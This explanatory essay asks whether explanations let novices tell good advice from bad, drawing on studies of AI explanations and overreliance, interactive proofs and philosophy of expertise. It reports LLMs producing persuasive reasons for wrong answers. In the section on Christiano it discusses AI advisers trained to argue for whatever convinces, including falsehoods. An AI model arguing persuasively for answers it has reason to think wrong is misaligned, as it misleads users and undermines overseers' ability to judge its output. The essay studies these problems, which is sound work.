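# When can an explanation inform someone who cannot solve the problem themselves?

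## What does it mean for an explanation to inform rather than persuade?

People often act on answers they could not have worked out themselves. A patient follows a diagnosis, a company buys software on an engineer's recommendation, and the adviser usually gives reasons along with the answer. Whether those reasons help the listener is an old question about expert testimony. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, have made it a practical question because they produce fluent reasons for wrong answers as readily as for right ones. According to one sceptical argument, such reasons are useless because people who can judge them did not need them, and they only persuade everyone else.

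A *novice* is someone who cannot solve the problem at hand in the time available, whatever else they know. For example, a cardiologist choosing a database is a novice. An *expert* is someone who can solve the problem unaided. An *explanation* is anything an adviser offers to support an answer, beyond the answer itself.

An explanation can mislead even when little in it is false. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. Participants saw an AI model's classification, and some also saw reasons written by an LLM in plain English. One photograph showed a dysplastic nevus, a mole that looks irregular but is not cancer. The model classified it as melanoma, and one of the LLM's reasons was "The shape of one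 half does not match the other half." According to Xu and colleagues, the LLM rarely invented signs. Here it matched the harmless mole's irregular appearance to the textbook criteria for cancer. A lay person can see whether the mole is lopsided but does not know how often harmless moles are lopsided too, and so cannot judge how strongly this suggests cancer.

In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xuhai Xu, the study's lead author, said that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while for someone less experienced "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them."

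### Solving, checking, understanding, trusting

Talk about such cases tends to run together four different things.

Checking a proposed answer can take far less work than finding the right one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses the example of asking an AI whether any path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit. Someone told only "yes" must search the maze or take the AI's word, but if the AI also draws a path, they can check the answer by tracing it. A drawn path that hits a wall doesn't prove the "yes" wrong, because another path might get through.

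Checking still takes knowledge, since the person with the maze must know what counts as a legal path. Fok and Weld connect this to work by the psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos on how groups settle on answers. One of Laughlin and Adamopoulos's conditions for a demonstrable answer was that members who cannot solve the problem know enough to recognise a solution. What the novice can check must also settle the question. If the maze has three exits and the question is which one is nearest, a drawn path to one exit is still easy to follow, but it gives almost no information about whether the other two are further away. Similarly, a novice can see that the mole is lopsided, but that does not settle the diagnosis.

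Someone can verify that an answer is right without understanding why. In cryptography, for example, zero-knowledge proofs convince a checker that a claim is true and reveal nothing else about it. People can also feel that they understand something when they don't. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood zippers, can openers and other devices, and then write out step by step how a few of them work. People rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations. They overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals or film plots.

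*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, meaning whether a person takes the advice in a given case. A person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Trusting an adviser with a good record is often sensible, but general trust in an adviser covers its bad answers as well as its good ones and does not help a person tell them apart.

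### The acceptance test

An explanation *informs* when it makes the listener's acceptance of an answer depend on whether the answer is right, and *persuades* when it raises acceptance either way. Telling these apart requires measuring both the *true acceptance rate* (the share of right answers the listener accepts) and the *false acceptance rate* (the share of wrong answers the listener accepts). If the rates are equal, the listener's acceptance is no evidence that the answer is right. A listener may be able to spot some wrong answers without an explanation, so an explanation informs only to the extent that it improves on that ability.

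Bayes' rule turns the two rates into a measure of how much being convinced is worth. In its odds form, which Arbital's *Bayes' rule* sets out, the prior odds times the likelihood ratio equals the posterior odds. Applied to advice:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{convinced})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{convinced})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{convinced}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{convinced}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

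The last fraction is the true acceptance rate divided by the false acceptance rate.

Suppose an adviser is right 60% of the time, so the odds that the advice is right are 1.5 before any explanation. Suppose also that explanations of right advice convince the listener 90% of the time. If explanations of wrong advice convince the listener 80% of the time, then the odds once the listener is convinced are multiplied by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. They rise to about 1.69, and the probability that the advice is right goes from 60% to about 63%. If explanations of wrong advice convince the listener only 20% of the time, the odds are multiplied by 4.5 and rise to 6.75, and the probability goes to about 87%.

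| | Wrong advice convinces 80% of the time | Wrong advice convinces 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the advice is right, if the listener is convinced | 63% | 87% |
| Chance the advice is right, if the listener is unconvinced | 43% | 16% |
| Share of all advice the listener accepts | 86% | 62% |
| Share of accept-or-reject decisions that are correct | 62% | 86% |

An adviser who wants agreement would choose the explanations in the left-hand column, which convince the listener 86% of the time. But a listener who accepted every answer without reading the explanation would decide correctly 60% of the time, and reading these explanations raises that only to 62%. Someone who studied only the right answers couldn't tell the two columns apart, because listeners accept 90% of the right answers in both. The listener can't easily tell them apart either, since being convinced by a wrong answer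 feels much like being convinced by a right one.

The rates depend on the listener, the explanation and the set of questions. For example, the same paragraph about a mole may inform a doctor but only persuade the doctor's patient.

### Ratings by the listener

Researchers often ask people whether an explanation satisfied them, which is much easier than measuring the two acceptance rates. But a satisfaction score doesn't measure whether the answer was right, so neither rate can be calculated from it. The evidence also suggests that satisfaction is not even a rough stand-in for the quality of an explanation.

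Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people choose the best ages for imaginary Americans to claim their Social Security pensions. After each practice problem, one group read an explanation based on the actual rules, another read text that sounded like an explanation but added no information, and a third read nothing. People liked the empty explanations about as much as the useful ones. On ten later problems without help, the group that had read useful explanations earned higher bonuses than either other group, and the group that had read empty ones did no better than the group that had read nothing. The experiment measured learning rather than acceptance, so it bears on the test indirectly, but it suggests that people's satisfaction with an explanation can be a poor guide to whether it has any content.

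People may even prefer explanations that help them less. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), participants judged the fat content of meals with help from a simulated AI. They caught more of the AI's errors when the explanation showed similar plates for comparison, yet they preferred and trusted the version that listed the main ingredients. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), which used hard science and mathematics problems, participants most often called an explanation helpful when an LLM had written it afterwards to argue for the answer. With that type they also accepted 58% of the wrong answers, more than with any other. The study had 25 people per condition, so the exact ranking deserves little weight.

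Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in an LLM's answers even when the added length didn't improve accuracy. They also distinguish calibration, whether stated confidence matches how often answers are right, from discrimination, whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A listener who assigns 60% confidence to every answer from the adviser above has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Reducing overconfidence is therefore useful, but it may not help people identify which answers are wrong.

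### Overreliance and complementary performance

*Overreliance* means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting AI advice that is right. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong AI advice that people accept.

Fok and Weld object to grading people by outcomes in this way. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, the person's best policy is to defer to the AI, yet the definition counts this as overreliance on the rare occasions when the AI is wrong. They would rather judge people by whether they defer to whoever is more likely to be right. The objection is fair if "overreliance" is meant as a criticism of the person. But the acceptance test needs the outcome-based definition because it describes whether people accepted the AI's wrong answers.

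A more demanding standard is *complementary performance*, meaning that a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2021) adopted this standard because earlier studies had found gains from explanations only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the team. In that situation, anything that makes people copy the AI more often will raise their accuracy, so an explanation can raise it through persuasion alone.

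Complementary performance has a blind spot where novices are concerned, and an example of Fok and Weld's brings it out. An AI that names what is in a picture, choosing from 1,000 possible labels, is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let users tell perfectly when it is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, accepts the right answers, solves the rest, and reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55%. Now put in a complete novice, whose accuracy alone is zero. The sum comes to 10%, exactly the AI's own score, so there is no complementary performance even though the explanations could not be more informative. Rejecting a wrong answer sends the novice back to a problem the novice cannot solve. The novice still gains something that accuracy does not record, namely knowing which answers not to act on and when to ask someone else. (On a yes-or-no question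 the difficulty disappears, because rejecting one answer supplies the other.)

None of this can show up in a study where the advice is always right, and a study with few errors can overstate the benefit of explanations. In the dermatology experiment, each participant saw ten correct AI verdicts and two wrong ones. LLM explanations raised accuracy the most overall, by 7.7 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the verdict with only a confidence score. With LLM explanations, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for an AI that was right only half the time, the explanations would have lowered accuracy by almost four points.

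Palod and colleagues made half of the answers in their study wrong because, when the AI is nearly perfect, people who trust everything look like good judges. This makes the study somewhat less realistic. People who see wrong answers half the time may become warier than they would be with an adviser that is seldom wrong, in which case the study's rates would not carry over unchanged.

### Prover and verifier

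Theoretical computer science has an exact counterpart to the two rates. In an *interactive proof*, a stronger party, the *prover*, argues for a claim, and a weaker party, the *verifier*, asks questions and decides whether to accept it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes the verifier as limited but trustworthy and the prover as powerful but untrustworthy. In a good procedure, an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability (*completeness*), and the verifier rarely accepts a false claim, whatever the prover says (*soundness*).

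Completeness therefore sets a minimum for the true acceptance rate, and soundness sets a maximum for the false acceptance rate. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, apply the scheme to a person questioning an LLM. They look for reviews that accept a false claim with probability at most δ and a true claim from an honest LLM with probability at least 1 − γ. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by at least (1 − γ)/δ. With γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, this minimum is 4.5, the same figure as in the better half of the worked example.

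No experiment can show that a verifier is sound "whatever the prover says". An experiment measures the false acceptance rate only for the wrong answers it included, as argued by the model that wrote the explanations. A more skilful persuader might raise that rate. Soundness has to hold against that persuader too, so it must come from how the verifier checks.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. Checking a randomly chosen requirement against fixed records gives the organiser some guarantee, because the LLM's eloquence can't affect which requirement is chosen. Asking the LLM whether it is sure gives none. The guarantee from a random check can be weak. If one of 20 requirements is violated, a single check misses the conflict 95% of the time, so an organiser who was 60% confident in the schedule should be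 only about 61% confident after the schedule passes.

More checks lower the false acceptance rate, but each one also adds a chance of rejecting a true claim, since the LLM may answer badly or the organiser may misread an entry. If each check wrongly fails a sound schedule 1% of the time, twenty checks will reject about 18% of sound schedules.

The classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out each check without error, but a verifier working at the edge of its knowledge rejects some good arguments and accepts some flawed ones. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), an LLM verifier questioned another LLM, and its accuracy fell to near chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions.

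## Why might every explanation be either redundant or merely persuasive?

The sceptical argument about explanations is a dilemma. It runs as follows:

1. A listener either can or cannot judge whether the reasons given for an answer are good.
2. Anyone who can judge the reasons for an answer could have found the answer unaided.
3. An explanation adds nothing for someone who could have found the answer unaided.
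4. If a listener cannot judge the reasons, any effect they have on that listener's acceptance is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.
5. Therefore every explanation either adds nothing or, at most, persuades.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. Premises 2 and 3 cover a dermatologist who reads a colleague's reasons for a diagnosis. According to the argument, a dermatologist who can tell that the reasons are good could have made the diagnosis. Premise 4 covers the patient, who reads the same reasons and cannot tell good ones from bad.

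### Can reasons tell an expert anything new?

Premise 3 resembles a puzzle about logic. In a valid deduction, the conclusion can't be false if the premises are true. The premises therefore seem to contain the conclusion already, which makes it hard to see what anyone learns by deducing it. In 1973 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction" and asked "in what other sense, then, does deductive reasoning give us new information?"

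D’Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, trace the puzzle to a standard way of measuring information, on which a statement carries more information the less probable it is:

$$\text{INF}(P)=-\log_2 \Pr(P)$$

Suppose Ann and Ben are each as likely to be at home as out, which gives four equally likely possibilities. The premises "At least one of them is at home" and "Ann is out" leave only one possibility, so together they carry 2 bits of information. "Ben is at home" follows from them and carries 1 bit on its own. But it rules out only possibilities that the premises already ruled out, so someone who adds it to the premises still has 2 bits. By the same calculation, a mathematician who derives a theorem from the axioms gains zero bits.

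Hintikka answered by distinguishing two kinds of information. Deduction can increase *surface information*, which a procedure can always calculate, but never *depth information*, which the formula measures and which no procedure can calculate in general. Hintikka thought the two were identical in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", because any argument there can be tested mechanically by checking every combination of true and false.

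D'Agostino and Floridi object that a test is of little use if nobody can finish it. An argument about two simple statements has four combinations of true and false to list, but an argument about fifty has more than a quadrillion. Shortcuts help with many arguments, but no method stays practical for all arguments as they get longer if P ≠ NP (roughly, if some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find), which is widely believed but unproved.

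D'Agostino and Floridi propose to grade deductions by how much a reasoner has to suppose. If Ann or Ben is at home and Ann is not, working out that Ben is at home takes no suppositions. A second example has the premises that Ann or Ben has a parcel, and that whichever of them has it is in London. To conclude that the parcel is in London, a reasoner can suppose that Ann has it, then suppose that she doesn't, and find that it is in London either way. D'Agostino and Floridi call these suppositions "virtual information" because they are not among the premises. A deduction that needs none is uninformative in their strict sense, and deductions that need suppositions within suppositions are deeper and harder to find.

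A reasoner with unlimited computing power who knew the axioms would know every theorem, so a proof would be redundant. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) treats this as an ideal that real reasoners approach as their computing resources grow. Premise 3 is true of the ideal reasoner. But a good explanation saves a real expert who would have needed an afternoon to find the answer most of that time, and the expert may learn something as well.

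The puzzle is also relevant to premise 2. Much of the work in a deep deduction is choosing what to suppose. Someone who would never have thought of the right supposition may still be able to follow the argument when given that supposition.

### Can a novice judge an expert's reasons?

The argument that novices can't judge reasons goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides*. There, Socrates and Critias discuss whether there could be a general knowledge of knowledge, which would let its owner tell who knows what. Socrates tests the idea on doctors. To find out whether a man is a doctor, one has to examine him about health and disease, checking whether what he says is true and what he does is right. In W.R.M. Lamb's 1927 translation, the person who could do this is "Nobody at all, it would seem, but a doctor." Someone with only the general knowledge could tell that the man knows something, but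 could not tell a doctor from a pretender.

This is premise 2 applied to medicine. Socrates considers the doctor's words and acts but leaves out results that anyone can see, such as whether the fever goes down. These results give a patient some evidence about the doctor, though they usually come too late to help with the current diagnosis.

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, distinguishes several things a layperson may lack. Hardwig could understand studies of how mass media affect voters but was not competent to judge their merits, and could not even read the work that supports relativity. A patient who asks the right questions may expose an obvious quack, but Hardwig writes that to settle a serious suspicion about a doctor, "I would have to know what doctors know." Experts are in the same position for most of what they rely on. Hardwig describes a particle-physics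 paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number.

Hardwig argues that if a patient has good reasons to believe that the doctor has good reasons for a diagnosis, the rational course is to defer, even if the doctor has dismissed an objection that still seems good to the patient. On this account the doctor's explanation adds hardly anything, because the patient would have the same grounds for accepting the diagnosis without it.

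Goldman (2001) says in *Experts* that Hardwig considers a layperson's reliance on experts necessarily blind. The word "blind" comes from a later Hardwig paper (1991), which first calls such trust "at least partially blind" and then drops the qualification. Goldman replies that novices who lack the expert's reasons may still have other reasons to think the expert's reasons are good, and he looks for some in the harder case where two experts disagree.

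Miller and Freiman's *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour* describes a similar reply from other critics, who point out that people usually have indirect evidence, such as a source's competence, sincerity and record of successful predictions. It also describes Miller's defence of Hardwig, which is that scientists sometimes announce discoveries based on defective evidence, and a colleague who hears such an announcement may have the same information as if the evidence were sound. The colleague will then accept the announcement in both cases or in neither, so Miller's point supports part of the dilemma even if the critics are right that trust need not be blind.

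### What happens when outsiders demand reasons anyway?

In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that demanding reasons from experts can make matters worse. Nguyen builds on Onora O'Neill's remark that transparency encourages deception. On this argument, public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts, who cannot understand many of the experts' actual reasons. This pushes experts to offer reasons that non-experts can follow, and the pressure distorts what experts say and do.

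Nguyen gives two explanations of why experts' reasons are inaccessible to non-experts. Some reasons are explicit but take training to assess, such as the evidence that a researcher tried many statistical analyses and reported the flattering one. Others are hard to put into words. A skilled paediatrician can see at a glance that a baby needs immediate attention, from skin tone, movement and eye contact taken together. Nguyen adds that overseers may have the skill but lack the time. A scientist who becomes a chief executive can't study every research department's work, and so is also a novice when assessing it.

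One of Nguyen's examples is the National Endowment for the Arts, a US agency that funds artists. Congressional critics accused it of mishandling money because plays it had supported sold few tickets, a measure everyone could understand. The agency could have said that the plays were daring or brilliant, but people without theatre training can't tell an honest judgement like that from favouritism.

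An agency in this position might invent commercial reasons for choices it made on artistic grounds. If critics can look up the sales figures, this no longer works, and the agency might consider only plays that will sell reasonably well and choose among those on merit. Or it might choose plays for their sales and no longer use its expertise to decide. Nguyen calls these responses deception, limitation and guidance.

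The reasons that outsiders can check may also have little to do with the question. For years, the website Charity Navigator ranked charities mainly by how low their running costs were. Donors could easily understand this figure, and Nguyen relied on it for years. But a charity that cuts its running costs too far can't hire the specialists it needs. Donors could confirm that a charity's running costs were low without learning whether it did much good.

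Nguyen still thinks transparency is worth having where the stakes are high and corruption is likely. The examples mostly concern institutions that outsiders judge by a number, year after year. They show that the pressure to give acceptable reasons can be strong, but not how badly it affects an adviser explaining one answer to one person.

### What if the adviser doesn't care about the truth?

Many of Nguyen's experts mean well, but Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, does not assume good intentions in Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*. Christiano wants a usable definition of a good action for an AI to take. It could be whatever a person would judge good after long, idealised reflection, but since nobody can carry that out, a more practical definition is whatever the person would judge good after hearing a detailed explanation of the action's advantages, disadvantages and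 alternatives. AI systems trained to make these explanations as compelling as possible would write them, so the person would have to tell good actions from bad ones using explanations that nobody had selected for honesty.

Christiano restates this as a problem about people. A user must make a decision in a complex field and consults experts, for example a consumer choosing financial products with the "help" of finance professionals. The experts don't care about the user or the truth. The user has little time but wants to decide nearly as well as the experts would if they cared. The user can control only the experts' incentives, which corresponds to a developer's control over how an AI is trained. For instance, the user could ask one expert for a recommendation, ask another to argue against it, and reward whichever is more persuasive.

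Incentives can amplify a small advantage for the truth, but they can't help if the best argument for a falsehood is more convincing. Suppose, to simplify, that a single adviser must argue for one answer to a yes-or-no question, earns a reward if the user accepts it, and can predict how convincing each argument would be. If the best argument for the right answer would convince the user 90% of the time and the best argument for the wrong answer 80% of the time, the adviser will always argue for the right answer, even though this user would be a poor judge of any one explanation. If the two figures are swapped, the adviser will always argue for the wrong answer.

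So in Christiano's setting, the user needs the arguments for right answers to be more convincing than the best case advisers can make for wrong ones. The user does not need to be able to find the answer, which premise 2 would require. Christiano leaves open whether right answers do have the more convincing arguments, and asks whether there is an "inherent gap" between what a system can work out and what it can convincingly justify to someone else.

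To find out, Christiano proposes an exercise lasting a few hours, with several experts, a judge who doesn't know their field and a hard question. Good results with human experts might not carry over to AI. People tend to follow the norms of civil discussion even when breaking them would benefit them, and they may not be very good at deception. An AI's way of thinking may also be much less familiar to the judge than another person's.

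### Does judging an answer take the ability to find it?

Everything in the dilemma depends on premise 2, and an ordinary bookkeeping problem is enough to show that it can be false.

The treasurer of a tennis club finds that the accounts show £63 more spending than the bank statement. There are 200 entries, and comparing each with its receipt takes about three minutes, so checking them all would take ten hours, but the treasurer has only one evening. After a couple of hours, the treasurer gives up and asks a bookkeeper, who says that the mistake is in the hall hire for March, which was entered as £181 although the receipt is for £118. The treasurer finds the receipt, sees that it is for £118, and calculates that the difference is £63.

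The treasurer could not solve the problem in the time available, yet could judge the bookkeeper's reason in three minutes. If the bookkeeper had named a correct entry, it would have matched its receipt and the treasurer would have rejected the answer. The explanation therefore informed the treasurer. (It did not show that the accounts are free of other mistakes, since two errors could cancel out.)

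A defender of the dilemma could reply that the treasurer could have found the mistake, given ten hours. This is true, since anyone who can check each candidate on a finite list can find the answer by checking them all. But if "could have found" means "could have found with unlimited time", premise 3 is false, because the explanation saved the treasurer a search there was no time to finish. If it means "could have found in the time available", premise 3 is much more plausible but premise 2 is false. The dilemma seems sound only if the phrase changes its meaning between the two premises. The puzzle about deduction depends on the same ambiguity, since only a reasoner with unlimited time already has all the conclusions that follow from what it knows.

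The example also somewhat weakens Nguyen's worry about reasons made for the public. The bookkeeper found the mistake through arithmetic, not by looking through receipts. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, and 63 is a multiple of nine, so the bookkeeper looked for amounts ending in 70, 81 or 92, which a swap would have raised by £63. The explanation left out this arithmetic. The bookkeeper chose the receipt as a reason for the treasurer's benefit, and it was the better one to give because it settled the question.

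This matters for AI, where a faithful account of how a system works may be too long to read. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that four things can't all be true at once: the environment is complex, the AI performs well, people can interpret the explanations, and the explanations are completely faithful to the AI's behaviour. The proof shows that if the other three conditions are met, the explanations can't be short. The paper recommends that AI governance assume explanations will remain unfaithful. This is a serious limit for someone who wants to predict what a system will do in general, but someone who only wants to know whether one answer is right may need much less, as the treasurer did.

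But suppose the treasurer asks whether the club should move its savings into an investment fund. An adviser says yes, because the fund has low fees, has done well for ten years and holds shares in many companies. The treasurer can confirm all of this in a few minutes and still not know whether the fund is a good choice. The adviser could have found several true and attractive facts about a bad fund, and the treasurer doesn't know what the adviser has left out or how much each fact should count. Weighing these reasons properly takes much the same knowledge as choosing a fund, so premise 2 is close to true in this case.

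In cases like this, the dilemma describes a real danger. Each fact the treasurer confirms makes the advice more convincing, but would do the same for many bad funds. The two cases differ in whether a wrong answer would probably have changed the result of the check. If the answers had been wrong, the receipt would have matched the accounts, but the fund's fees could have been just as low.

In some fields this difficulty may affect nearly every question. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* uses the term "cognitive islands" for domains in which it takes expertise to evaluate other experts, because non-experts have no test for expertise and can't borrow one from a connected domain. Moral and aesthetic judgement are plausible examples, but bookkeeping is not, because anyone can see whether the figures agree.

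There are several proposed ways out of the dilemma:

- Some answers take far less work to check than to find, as with the mistake in the accounts.
- An adviser can divide a long argument into steps that a novice can check one at a time.
- Two advisers can argue for opposing answers, which gives each a motive to point out what the other has left out.
- Developers can train a model to write explanations that a weaker reader is able to check.
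- An explanation can teach listeners enough that they become able to judge it.
- A listener who can't check any of the reasons can look for evidence about the adviser instead.

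## Do explanations help people tell good AI advice from bad?

Most experiments on this question have used the kinds of explanation that AI products already offer, such as highlighted words, short arguments and quotations from sources. In one experiment, Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The researchers picked questions on which their AI was about as accurate as an unaided person (84% on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT), so participants could not do much better just by copying it. Everyone who got advice saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted text for the reviews or a sentence or two of argument for the LSAT.

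The AI's advice helped, but adding explanations did not measurably improve people's accuracy. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting that answer. Explanations brought no significant gain over confidence scores on the other two tasks either.

These averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and, on the beer reviews and the LSAT, lowered it when the AI was wrong. They mostly persuaded people to follow the advice, whether or not it was right. On the LSAT, this happened because wrong advice came with an argument as polished as right advice did. The researchers shortened a test-preparation book's explanations of the right answers to two sentences at most, then wrote arguments for the wrong options in the same tone and at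 the same length. An AI whose reasons became visibly confused whenever its answer was wrong would mislead people less.

Book reviews were an exception, with highlights raising people's accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes for themselves, and may have learned from them to rely on the AI less.

As a remedy, Bansal and colleagues also tried having the AI show the case for its second choice as well as its first when its confidence was low. People then agreed with it less often on those questions, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. They still had to work out which of the low-confidence answers were wrong.

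### Highlights that settle a question and highlights that don't

Fok and Weld explain results like these by arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They illustrate this with two uses of highlighting.

Suppose someone asks an AI where Albert Einstein was born. The AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the words in an encyclopaedia article that give Ulm as his birthplace. If the reader trusts the encyclopaedia, those words are enough to confirm the answer. Now suppose the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights its enthusiastic opening, where the reviewer is stunned by the special effects. The reviewer goes on to complain about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. To discover this, the reader has to read the whole review, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

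The two explanations have the same format, so format can't explain why only one of them is useful. Faithfulness to the AI's reasoning can't explain it either, because the highlighted opening may be what led the AI to output "positive".

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where they judged that it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three, which include Bansal and colleagues' work, showed a gain both with and without explanations.

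This pattern is striking but not strong evidence. Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves, when the results were already public, and found only five successes. One of the five is a quiz experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber. Bansal and colleagues, including Weld, had earlier listed what appears to be the same experiment as lacking complementary performance, because the AI alone beat top trivia players. A better test would vary how hard the decision or the check is and see whether the effect of explanations changes.

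### Two ways for a decision to be hard

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) varied how difficult the decision was. Their 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested an answer and, for about half of the participants, also highlighted the words that had counted most for and against that answer.

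Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI:

$$d = 1-\frac{a-0.2}{0.8}$$

Here *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, which can't fall below 0.2 with five options. *d* ranges from 0, when everyone chooses the same profession, to 1, when people split evenly. For the biographies that mattered for the results, it ranged from 0.1 (92% agreement) to 0.66 (about 47%). The formula measures disagreement rather than error, so a biography that nearly everyone misread would count as easy.

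Each participant saw 19 AI suggestions, five of which were wrong. For the wrong ones, Zhang and colleagues chose biographies on which most volunteers in a pilot had disagreed with the AI, so a participant who agreed with it on these had probably followed its advice.

On easy biographies, people who saw highlights agreed with the AI's wrong answers less often than people who didn't. Agreement rose with difficulty in both groups, but it rose faster with highlights, and on the hardest biographies highlights no longer reduced it. This interaction between difficulty and highlights was statistically significant (p = .039). Accuracy, meaning whether people chose the right profession, showed a similar trend, but it was not significant (p = .118). The two measures can differ because there were five options, so someone who rejects the AI's wrong answer of "surgeon" may still wrongly choose "professor".

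The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When Zhang and colleagues divided the biographies into easy, medium and hard, the two groups did not differ significantly at any level. They also analysed only the wrong suggestions, so the highlights may simply have made people warier of all advice. Even with highlights, people given wrong advice did worse than people given none, including on easy biographies.

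Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, seem at first to have found the opposite. In five experiments, a total of 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

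In the first experiment, the drawn path did not change overreliance on small mazes (10 squares by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25). On large mazes (50 by 50) it reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also raised accuracy. Explanations therefore helped only with the hard mazes, whereas with biographies they helped, if at all, with the easy ones.

The results are consistent because mazes and biographies are hard in different ways. A large maze takes more effort to search than a small one, but the rule for a valid path is the same, and everyone knows it. A drawn path lets people trace the route instead of searching for it, which saves more effort in larger mazes. A biography is hard to classify when it fits more than one profession, as it might for a physician who teaches at a university, but it takes about as long to read as an easy one. Highlighting "patients" points to a word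 the reader can already see, and doesn't help them decide how much it should count against "students".

Explanations can also protect people from wrong answers on mazes in a way they can't on biographies. If only one exit is right, any path to another exit has to cross a wall, whereas many true words in a biography can support the wrong profession. On an easy biography, readers probably know the answer already and can see that the AI relied on the wrong word. As in the dilemma, only people who didn't need the explanation can judge it. On a large maze, the explanation helps people who would have struggled to find the exit themselves.

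Neither team varied both kinds of difficulty in one experiment, so this account fits the two results without having faced a direct test.

### Arguments and quotations from language models

The AIs in these experiments were classifiers or simulations. LLMs write paragraphs that name facts and draw conclusions from them, which might give a reader more to check. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with an early, GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. They asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true, using claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also read ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, and others read the claim with ChatGPT's verdict and a short explanation it had written from those paragraphs.

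ChatGPT's explanations made people more accurate overall, but less accurate on the claims ChatGPT got wrong. Across all claims, people were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the Wikipedia paragraphs and 74% with ChatGPT's explanations. The explanations were also quicker to read, taking about one minute per claim compared with two and a half for the paragraphs. ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly, but when its explanation was wrong, people were right only 35% of the time. That is worse than guessing at random and worse than the 49% they managed without help on the same claims.

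On a true-or-false question, anyone who answers wrongly when the AI is wrong has given the same answer as the AI. People who read ChatGPT's explanations therefore agreed with 87% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones, so their agreement multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 1.3. People who read the Wikipedia paragraphs never saw ChatGPT's answer, but they reached the same one in 79% of the cases where it was right and 46% of those where it was wrong, which gives a multiplier of about 1.7. The multiplier for people with no help was about 1.2. If these rates stayed the same, the explanations would lead to higher overall accuracy than the paragraphs only with an AI that was right more than about 70% of the time.

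Participants often said an explanation looked convincing even when its reasoning or quotation was wrong, especially if it quoted the retrieved passages. Others said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones.

In another version of the experiment, Si and colleagues showed people the explanation and the Wikipedia paragraphs together, with citations linking each argument to a paragraph so that readers could look it up. This reduced overreliance, but people were no more accurate than those who had only the paragraphs.

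Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind later separated evidence from argument more finely. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), they asked people to check sentences written by Google's Gemini model. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups saw different parts of this output. The main comparison covered the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, where it was right only about 60% of the time.

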